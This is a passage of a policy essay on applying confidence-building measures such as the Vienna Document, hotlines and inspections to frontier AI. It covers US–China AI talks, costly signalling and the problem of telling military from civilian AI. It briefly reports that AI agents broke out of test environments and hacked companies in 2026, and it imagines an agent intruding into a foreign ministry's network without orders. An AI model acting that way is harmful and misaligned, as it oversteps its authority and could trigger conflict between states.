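# How well traditional confidence-building measures fit privately built, general-purpose AI

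## What the classic measures are and what they take for granted

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary and not legally binding, by which states reduce each other's fear of attack or misunderstanding. For example, a government might announce a military exercise in advance or keep a direct line open to a rival government. The United Nations' disarmament office defines CBMs as planned procedures to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build mutual trust between countries. Ioana Puscas treats that definition as standard in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). She notes that such steps are centuries old, but that the term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to announce their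 major military manoeuvres.

CBMs mostly supply information and do not limit what weapons a state may own. A government that receives notice of 12,000 troops on exercise next door, for example, learns something useful even though no rule forbids the exercise. Arms limits cap or ban weapons, as the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) did when it capped tanks and artillery between the Atlantic and the Urals. Verification, in the strict sense, means checking that states comply with a legal obligation of that kind, for instance by sending inspectors to count tanks. These categories overlap in practice, since the CFE Treaty also included data exchanges and some CBMs come with inspections. Governments also disagree about what CBMs are for. Puscas found that in UN talks on autonomous weapons, some governments accept CBMs only alongside a binding treaty, while others want them for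 their own sake.

### Five types of measure

The classic measures fall into five types.

- Direct communication gives leaders or commanders a line they can use in a crisis, such as the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963.
- Advance notification means that a state announces a military activity before it begins. The United States and Russia tell each other about missile tests in this way.
- In an information exchange, states hand over data on a fixed schedule, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention do with their yearly returns on laboratories.
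- Observation and inspection let foreign officers see for themselves. In April 2015 Russian inspectors went to watch Joint Warrior, a NATO exercise off Scotland.
- Rules and constraints govern conduct, as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement does for American and Russian warships that meet at sea.

Other lists group the measures differently. The UN's repository of military CBMs, which Puscas summarises, puts hotlines, notifications and data exchanges under a single heading and adds training and joint projects. A UN expert group on outer space used a simpler division in 2013, between measures about capabilities and measures about behaviour. That distinction matters for AI because a rival's conduct may be much easier to describe in an agreement than its software.

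### The Vienna Document and its record

The Vienna Document combines most of these types in one text, so it is the natural model case. States of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) first adopted it in 1990. The current version, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), is a political commitment by all 57 participating states, including Russia and the United States, and covers forces in Europe and Central Asia.

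Each December the states exchange data on the organisation, manpower and major weapons of their armed forces. They also report their defence plans and budgets. A state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise that brings together 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks, with further thresholds for armoured vehicles and artillery. At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks it must also invite observers. The document also limits how many exercises above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks a state may hold in three years. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) gives the same thresholds of 9,000 and 13,000 troops, in an account of a proposal to lower them. In 1975 the Helsinki states promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres above 25,000 troops.

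Inspectors can check some of this on the ground. Every state must accept up to three inspections of its territory a year, and separate evaluation visits compare the December data with what a unit has. Between 1992 and 2012, participating states averaged about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year. The system kept working for a time even during a war. By October 2014, months after Russia seized Crimea, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits to Ukraine and 11 states in five visits to Russia, though monitors could not enter Crimea.

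The weak point was the troop threshold. *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023) describes a long dispute over the size of Russian exercises. NATO members complained that Russia split large exercises into parts, each below 13,000 troops, and so escaped observation. This was possible because the notification rule applies only to individual activities under a single operational command. Russia also labelled some of the parts "snap exercises", surprise tests of readiness, and argued that notice would defeat their purpose. By 2020, Western forces were also holding more short-notice exercises near borders.

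In January 2022 Latvia asked under the document to inspect Russian forces near the border with Belarus, and Russia refused, citing Covid-19. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026), the British diplomat Ankur Narayan describes what followed. On 26 January Russia told the other OSCE states that its joint exercise with Belarus did not reach the threshold for notification. Other governments invoked the document's risk-reduction procedure, which lets a state demand an explanation of unusual military activity. Russia stayed away from every meeting and invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

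A year later Russia left the data exchange as well. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) dates the letter announcing the decision to 16 January 2023. Russia argued in the letter that the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia and that Ukraine had declined to take part, so any Russian data would end up in their hands. Rosa Hernández (2023) reports in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* that 50 states had supplied their data for that year and four more had done so late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years. Russia also had grievances, including a large French-led exercise that its delegation said it had learned about from the press. The rift continued in June 2025, when the Russian Delegation to the OSCE (2025) acknowledged three requests to explain why Russia had sent no data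 for 2024 and answered with accusations against Ukraine and Western states.

In August 2022, Sergey Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, gave one reason for the breakdown. Without trust, he said, the verification mechanism "actually becomes a source of intelligence information". He had an obvious motive for saying so, but the point holds for any exchange between enemies, because data that reassures a neighbour in peacetime also helps that neighbour choose targets in a war.

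The Vienna Document still had value. It did little to prevent the invasion and was never designed to, as Rosa-Hernández observes, but it helped Ukraine and NATO members call out the build-up in public, and a refused inspection is itself a warning. Narrow measures can also survive the collapse of broader ones. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, and said that all information exchange under it had stopped. The day after that statement, a deputy foreign minister confirmed that Russia would still give notice of missile tests, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023).

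Any measure for AI should be compared with this mixed record. The evasion, the refusals and the fear of espionage all arose over soldiers and tanks, which are among the most visible forms of military power. Measures for AI would face the same problems, along with others that come from the technology.

### Four assumptions, and why AI strains them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers train one by running huge amounts of text and other data through a learning program, which produces a file of numbers called the weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models,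 whose weights are published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own with tools such as a browser or a command line. Its user may set a goal and look only at the outcome.

The Vienna Document takes for granted that the state controls the forces it reports. The ministry that reports a tank brigade also pays for it and gives it orders, so it can keep a promise about where the brigade will be next month. Frontier models, however, belong mostly to companies. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a set of workshop proceedings that shares its title with Puscas's study, points out that most developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) are outside government. Many CBMs will therefore need to involve more than states. Open weights add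 to the problem, since neither the company nor its government can vouch for what other people do with a downloaded model. An AI agent may also do something that no official ordered and that no official knows about when a rival state asks about it.

Space policy faced a version of this problem earlier. Puscas recounts that governments negotiated at length over CBMs for outer space, but the process stalled, partly because they wanted to protect their secrets. Commercial operators with satellites to protect then worked out best practices among themselves, which she calls "unofficial CBMs". Reassurance is therefore still possible under private ownership, but ownership changes who has to supply it and whether a foreign government will believe them.

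The second assumption is that inspectors can see and count what a measure covers. A threshold of 250 tanks is useful because an inspector can tell 250 from 400. Model weights are files on a disk, and copying them leaves the original in place, so inspectors have nothing comparable to observe. Counting copies would also reveal little, because a single copy running on thousands of chips can do far more work than a hundred idle ones. Inspectors could count chips and data centres, which are physical, but this would show how much computing a country can do and wouldn't show what its models can do with it.

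Even a foundation model's owner may not know what it can do. Shoker and colleagues note that developers often discover new capabilities only through further tests after training. A general staff, by contrast, can at least report its own forces accurately. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises the same worry about armed forces in general, because leaders may find it harder to judge who is stronger as military power moves into software. The paper adds that AI used for intelligence work could instead make military power much more transparent. That would reduce governments' need for voluntary disclosure about tanks and ships, but it would help less with software on a private server.

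A yearly data exchange also assumes that forces change slowly. The December figures are useful because most of the brigades in them will still exist in June. The rules change even more slowly than the forces. According to the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, the 2011 version ended an 11-year deadlock over modernisation, and the participating states have not agreed a full update since. Frontier developers, by contrast, release better models within months and can change a model already in use by training it further, so a December declaration could describe a model that has been replaced by spring.

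Armies, too, have started to change too fast for yearly reporting. They still change more slowly than software, but the gap is shrinking. In June 2026 the OSCE's Secretary General, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed modernising instruments such as the Vienna Document. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026) lists his five points, which include moving away from numerical parity and replacing the rigid exchange of historical data with a shared, constantly updated picture of the situation. Drones and AI were a central theme of the conference.

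Finally, the classic measures assume that everyone can recognise a military object, as they can with battle tanks, which civilians have no use for. The CNAS paper describes AI as a general-purpose technology like the computer or the internal combustion engine, "not a discrete technology like missiles or aircraft". The same model weights can help draft an invoice or plan a military operation. Existing forums reflect the same assumption. Shoker and colleagues observe that rule-making under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concentrates on things governments have identified as weapons, and so leaves out generative AI, which could still influence a conflict.

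Some types of measure depend on the four assumptions more than others. A data exchange like Vienna's depends on all of them, because a ministry has to own the objects, count them, expect them to last the year and know which ones belong on the form. A hotline works as long as somebody in government finds out that there is something to call about. With private developers that is not guaranteed, but it is a much weaker requirement.

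### Two starting positions

One body of opinion holds that CBMs suit AI unusually well. In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to propose measures for foundation models. Shoker and colleagues list what they came up with:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
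- model, transparency and system cards, in which a developer describes a model and its risks
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people tell where an image or text came from
- collaborative red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and table-top exercises
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

Shoker and colleagues favor non-binding measures mainly because they are flexible and can grow more specific as the technology changes. Such a measure needs fewer parties than a treaty and takes less time to negotiate, and a government that hesitates to stake its full credibility on a treaty may still agree to it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *The Washington Quarterly* in 2021 that CBMs can start small and build into formal rules, and the workshop proceedings present this approach as especially useful where trust is low. Shoker and colleagues also argue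 that work on what a model can do is partly separate from work on making it safe, so companies can share safety tests with rivals without handing over the methods that make their models better.

That second argument is weaker. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon is a safety tool, but its score also measures capability, which is the kind of information Shoigu said he did not want to give away. The proceedings acknowledge that states dislike security agreements that require much openness about their capabilities.

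Flexibility also has a drawback. According to the proceedings, CBMs can easily be modified "(and discarded)", and Russia needed only a letter to leave the Vienna data exchange. Flexibility makes an agreement's terms easier to change, but governments can revise them every six months and still not know which event they should notify each other about, or whether a company will tell them that it has happened.

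Puscas writes that diplomats can learn from existing CBMs how to word an agreement and where hostile states have found common ground before. But because AI is complex, scales easily and is used in very different fields, she writes, the old measures may not serve as templates, "or only with limited use". She does not oppose flexibility, and delegates at a workshop that UNIDIR held with states in May 2024 praised it. Some pointed out that governments had agreed on CBMs for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is. Others doubted that traditional approaches would work for a technology with so many civilian uses, and wanted industry involved.

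The two camps' lists of measures show that they are closer than their opening claims suggest. Puscas's suggestions for AI include national strategies, talks between armed forces about doctrine, a code of conduct for autonomous weapons and the sharing of good practice in testing. They include no advance notice of large activities, no counts of anything and no inspections. The 2023 list keeps the hotline, but most of its other measures were already practices of AI companies and software engineers. People applying confidence-building to AI thus dropped much of the Vienna Document without quite saying so.

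They may have been right to, but a list of instruments does not settle what the instruments are supposed to achieve. Puscas says the first question for governments to decide is "Build confidence about what exactly?" In Vienna, the aim was confidence that the troops across the border were not about to attack. Governments have yet to agree on an answer for a model that a company trains and that millions of civilians use alongside a few armies.

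## What rival states would need to be reassured about

As Puscas notes, early confidence-building measures concentrated on the danger of surprise attack, and governments only later used them in a wider range of disputes. This narrow aim made reassurance easier. An army has to gather troops, fuel and tanks before it can invade, so a neighbour knew what to look for. The defence ministry that offered the reassurance also held the evidence for it. The truth was usually reassuring, because most military exercises were not preparations for an attack.

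Rival states would need to be reassured about more than one danger from AI. Puscas sorts the risks into two clusters: faults in the technology itself, such as safety failures and weak cybersecurity, and risks to global security, namely miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. These categories are useful for identifying what can go wrong, but they don't explain how a diplomat could reassure a worried rival.

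A survey at UNIDIR's May 2024 workshop suggests why governments have not gone further. Delegates scored possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. A proposal that states identify the riskiest uses of AI and agree on principles for them scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but only 3.2 for acceptability. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored 3.3 for impact and 3.7 for acceptability. The gaps are small and the sample was limited, but the delegates seem to have found it easier to describe their own plans than to agree with rivals on what is dangerous.

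### Five fears

A government could have at least five distinct fears about a rival's AI, and each calls for a different reassurance.

Covert military use is the concern closest to the old fear of surprise attack. A government may worry that a rival's armed forces are secretly using a general-purpose model to plan operations or break into networks. In the South China Morning Post (2024), an American official complained that Beijing was rapidly deploying AI across civilian, military and national security sectors, often in ways that Washington thought harmful to its own security and its allies'. An account of what the armed forces use their models for might help, supported by contracts and usage logs, which a company can see if it runs the model for the military on its own servers.

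Another fear is that a rival will gain a sudden and decisive lead. Many people in the American industry expect the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, to have it improve itself, leaving everyone else behind. A state could reassure its rivals by saying that no such project is close, but this is very hard to prove, because a tour of its known data centres would not rule out a hidden one. In the Los Angeles Times, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described a suspicion among Americans that China's stated focus on practical applications is a "fake out" for an AGI programme hidden in the mountains.

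Governments may also fear that a rival will lose control of a system that then does serious harm. The rival's intentions hardly matter here. Governments need reassurance that the developers are competent, and that they test their systems, can shut them down and would give warning if one escaped. Companies hold most of the evidence for this.

Misattribution is a separate danger, and its worst harm comes from the victim's response. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese ministry's network without orders, much as agents broke out of their test environments and hacked other companies in 2026. Chinese officials might have only hours to decide whether Washington had attacked them. They would need to hear that nobody in the American government ordered the intrusion, and to see records of the agent's instructions before they believed it.

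Finally, criminals or terrorists may misuse a model that a company built for ordinary customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen. The victim's government would want to know that its rival had not helped the attackers and was now trying to stop them. The company may have account records that identify the attackers, but if they downloaded open weights, perhaps nobody has such records.

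| Fear | Statement that would calm it | Evidence that would make it believable | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert military use | "Our forces use this model for supply and translation, and not to plan attacks." | Contracts, logs of use, a list of the units with access | The defence ministry, and the company if it runs the model |
| Sudden decisive lead | "We have no secret project that could leave you defenceless." | Size of training runs, use of data centres, test results for unreleased models | AI companies and data centre owners |
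| Loss of control | "We test our systems, can shut them down and will warn you if one escapes." | Safety test results, incident records, reports by outside testers | AI companies, and any testers they admit |
| Agent's action mistaken for a state attack | "Nobody in our government ordered this, and we are stopping it." | The agent's instructions and logs, a shutdown that the victim can observe | The company running the agent, hosting firms and the victim |
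| Misuse by third parties | "Criminals did this, and we are helping you find them." | Account records, arrests, tests of the model's safeguards | AI companies and police; for open weights, possibly nobody |

Covert military use is the only concern for which a government holds much of the evidence itself. For the other concerns, it would first have to get the facts from companies, and after an attack by an AI agent it might need them within hours.

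### Why a statement alone does little

Governments need evidence because of what political scientists call the security dilemma. Robert Jervis described it in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*: the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. A neighbour arms in response, the first state takes this as proof of hostility, and both can end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight. Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and other states can't tell the two apart.

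American export controls on AI chips fit this pattern. U.S. officials say the controls protect national security, while Chinese officials see them as an effort to hold China back. If China then builds up its own chip industry and hides more of its work, U.S. officials have more reason to be suspicious and a stronger case for tighter controls.

Two governments that both want safety can't reassure each other just by saying so, because a government with hostile plans would say the same thing. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, since the sender gives up nothing by making it and honest and dishonest senders would both make it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that Washington is hiding a dangerous project. If the American government would deny it whether or not the project existed, the denial leaves their estimate at 50%.

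A costly signal is different because a dishonest state would hesitate to send it. Suppose that nine in ten governments with nothing to hide would admit foreign testers to their leading laboratories, but only one in ten with a secret project would. A rival that put the chance of a secret project at 50% should lower its estimate to 10% once a government admits the testers. Andrew Kydd developed this logic in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) and used it to explain how the Cold War ended. In 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut half a million troops, which a Soviet leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do. The sacrifice must be small enough for an honest state to accept in exchange for trust, but large enough that a dishonest state would rather forgo the trust.

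Unenforceable promises have already failed between the United States and China on hacking. In 2015 the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The word "knowingly" would cause the same problem in an AI agreement, because a government could always say that it did not know what a private developer was doing, and sometimes that would be true.

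Private ownership also weakens costly signals. If an American company delays a powerful model for safety reasons, the company bears the cost. Chinese officials learn that its managers are cautious, but they learn little about the American government's plans.

Some signals could still require a state to give something up. Frontier models are good at finding flaws in widely used software, and an intelligence agency can use unrepaired flaws for spying. A government that reports flaws so they can be fixed gives up some of its chances to spy. It could keep the most valuable flaws secret, so the signal would be partial, but it would still give up more than it would by declaring peaceful intent.

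### When the truth is alarming

A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that CBMs would help, because evidence makes an alarming truth more alarming. The argument has four steps:

1. CBMs work by giving a rival information.
2. Information calms a rival only if the truth is reassuring.
3. The leading AI states are racing for a decisive lead.
4. So they have nothing calming to disclose.

The opening premise is mostly right, although rules of conduct such as the Incidents at Sea Agreement help even when neither navy reveals its plans.

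The second premise is slightly too strong, because even an unpleasant truth can reassure a rival if it is better than what the rival already suspects. If China has no hidden AGI programme, for instance, proof of this would calm some Americans even though the two countries remain competitors. There is some reason to think it has none. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese were less focused on AGI than Americans were. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, said that the Chinese see several races and are putting their own effort into spreading AI through the economy.

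Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that this was a choice. He points to Chinese developers who complain that they lack computing power and may never catch up. Under either explanation, the truth would ease American fears of a hidden programme, but the Chinese government might not want to document its weakness. American officials might not believe such an admission anyway, because they remember earlier negotiations in which China claimed to be behind and won concessions.

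Aalok Mehta, also of CSIS, said in May 2026 that American policymakers saw AI as a "winner-takes-all race" and that formal talks with China on governing it had almost no support. To be candid, the United States would then have to disclose that several companies are trying to build AGI and that the government wants them to get there first. More detail would hardly reassure China. Remler says that Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic held back, impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". The sceptic is therefore largely right about the fear of a decisive lead. Calming that fear would take arms control, in which states change what they do, for example by accepting a verified limit on training.

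But the conclusion extends this result to fears where it does not apply. A government that is racing as hard as it can may still be telling the truth when it says that it did not send an agent into a rival's network. It has a strong reason to say so, and the rival has a strong reason to want to know, because retaliation for an accident or an attack by criminals could start a conflict that neither side chose. The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, as Puscas recounts, even while they were competing in nuclear arms.

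This reply has limits, because a state that had ordered an attack would also blame a runaway agent. The victim would need the logs as well as the call. Racing states also have reasons to hide their accidents, since an incident report may reveal what a model can do and may encourage the other side to press ahead. Interviewed for WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), the former State Department official Seth Center suggested that Beijing might see American companies' safety warnings as an opportunity for Chinese companies to keep selling models around the world while Americans struggled with their doubts.

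The reply also assumes that both governments fear accidents. When American officials first formally raised the subject with China, they came away thinking that the Chinese side did not fear accidents.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

At their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American team, which included Commerce Department officials. The Chinese team came from the foreign ministry, three economic and technology ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

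Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Center said the Chinese officials were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan's explanation was that they naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

The choice of delegates may have contributed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. The newsletter Geopolitechs noted that the foreign ministry's North American department, rather than its arms control department, led the Chinese team. China's science ministry and internet regulator also took part, so the contrast between the delegations was not total. Brookings' *How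 the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also calls the meeting a mismatch but says that it focused on military uses of AI.

These accounts come largely from the American side, and former negotiators have an interest in presenting their own team as the serious one. The public statements only partly support them. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compares the two governments' statements. The American government said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had taken a stern stance on American "restrictions and pressure". But the ministry also acknowledged that AI poses risks and called for the UN to lead on governance, and *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (Global Times, 2024) lists technology risks among the subjects discussed.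 So Chinese officials did talk about risk, though perhaps not the risks the Americans considered most urgent.

The delegations were worried about different things. The Americans wanted to discuss loss of control and harmful Chinese uses of AI. The Chinese complaint about chips is best understood as a fear that the United States will gain a decisive lead, since China may never catch up without advanced chips. No safety report from an American laboratory could calm that fear. The export controls also made it easy to see American talk of safety as another way to slow China down.

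In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, the one agreement their governments reached before Biden left office. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, treat it as the most significant result of the talks. The United States had already made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so the agreement required nothing new from Washington.

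### What each government said it feared in 2026

Chinese officials spoke about loss of control much more openly in 2026. On 15 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and promised to work against its abuse and misuse, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should keep AI's development under human control. Center, who remains sceptical of Beijing, told WVIA that more Chinese researchers now took the risks seriously and that having several capable models of its own had given China confidence.

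On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest list of concerns. In September he named autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments had by then agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up an incident channel. In November Bessent added that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), which is close to the fear of misattribution. President Trump, who had resisted new guardrails in September, said on 20 November that the technology "may be too super"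 and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

Public statements like these also offer little reassurance, because both governments gain from looking responsible whether or not they mean what they say. The two may mean different things by the same words. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that when Xi asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting China's technology industry and national security from foreigners.

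Private discussions offer some further evidence that the worries are shared. In Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026), R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, said that "mutual anxiety" about AI's impact united the two countries if anything did. Kimmel also asked people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues, and people involved in unofficial ones on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks by value and feasibility.

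Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the veterans of official talks gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive discussion: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the top topics were AI's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Most of these involve threats from third parties, and he thinks the two governments' interests generally align on them.

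The two governments were still acting on the fear of a decisive lead. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The same day, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

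## Telling military from civilian AI, and what an inspector would learn

A government could ease a rival's fear of covert military use by inviting the rival's inspectors to look, as states do under the Vienna Document. The visit only works if the inspectors can recognise military use and the host can accept whatever else they learn. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article in *International Organization* by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, builds a theory of arms control on these conditions, and several later writers on AI start from it.

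### Detection and disclosure

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and Vaynman and Volpe point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. Dual use alone therefore can't explain why some negotiations succeed and others fail. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the military version looks different, is developed separately, or is deployed differently, and on how long it takes to convert the civilian version to military use. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter because it has heavy guns and armour. When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat without hiding the technology, so its rival needs better intelligence or closer inspections to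 catch it.

Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. High integration makes an inspection riskier for the host. Inspectors who examine one type of drone may find a weakness that other drones share, or notice unrelated weapons kept at the same base. In a civilian factory, they may learn trade secrets.

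When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is in use everywhere, there may be no inspection that satisfies both governments. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". For example, on a scale of access from 0, where inspectors see nothing, to 10, where they see everything, the inspecting state may need 7 to be confident of catching a violation, while the host may tolerate no more than 4.

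| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Examples | What states managed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Limits, with various kinds of checking |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, aircraft, tanks, artillery | Limits that states check by their own intelligence or by restricted inspections |
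| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006 | Talks at most, and no agreement |

Nuclear technology shows how states can accept extensive access. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But nuclear plants are separate from a country's other defences, and the officials raised no concerns about secrets beyond the nuclear programme. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

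A technology can also move from one row of the table to another. In 1964 the superpowers tried to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting their missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides reached the first limits on long-range missiles.

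During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both built spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and their armed forces and economies came to depend on space. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information through inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases. They count 23 as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral. The result is impressive, although the same two people defined the categories and judged the cases. Some of the support is also thin. Motor vehicles count as a strong case for the dead zone, yet no government seems to have tried to limit them. The satellite case is more persuasive. In June 1979 the superpowers signed a treaty on long-range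 missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling, so bad relations alone cannot explain the difference.

### Three places to look for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that any sign of military use would lie deep in a system's code, and that governments would refuse to open code that might expose other weapons or commercial products. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), a notice for a talk they gave at Stanford University, makes the same argument about foundation models. But an inspector could look for military AI in a model, a data centre or soldiers' equipment, and the chances of finding it differ among the three.

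AI models are the hardest case. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) notes that a model for medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and that one for customer support could analyse intelligence. Converting a model to military use may take only new instructions or a little more training, so it is fast and leaves the file looking much the same. Military and civilian AI are also closely integrated. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies, such as Anduril with OpenAI and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Disclosure is also unusually dangerous, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, not just information about it.

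A company might train a special version of its model on classified targeting data, which would make that version identifiable as military. But inspectors would have to read the classified data to confirm this.

According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, though research needs relatively few chips. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, considers compute the most promising input for telling civilian from military AI, but he adds that the same machines can run climate models or military simulations. An outsider who finds a large data centre may therefore still not know whether it serves civilian or military users.

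How much an inspection would disclose depends on what the site is used for. Inspectors at a site that only trains one commercial model can learn only about that company, but if the site also handles intelligence work, they may learn about that too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore advises governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military installations and from other kinds of computing.

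Fielded applications vary most in how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses. A tank with AI targeting still looks like a tank, and inspectors can count it as before. CISAC suggests that studying how AI changes existing weapon platforms may be more productive, since governments have a better chance of controlling those. But Vaynman and Volpe rate military drones as easy to distinguish from civilian ones until 2006 and hard afterwards. Planning software on a headquarters computer gives no outward sign of its use.

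An inspector can see a tank's gun but not whether a person or a program picks the target. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility that secure devices could prove how a drone's chips make decisions, and perhaps that a particular drone is non-military. But the drone's owner could stop the verification at any moment, and governments would first have to turn their promises into rules a device can check.

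### A visit to a shared data centre

Suppose foreign observers visit a data centre with 50,000 AI chips. The site serves commercial customers, fulfils a defence contract and trains a new model. By counting the racks and looking at the cooling plant and electrical substation, the observers get a fair idea of how much computing the site can do.

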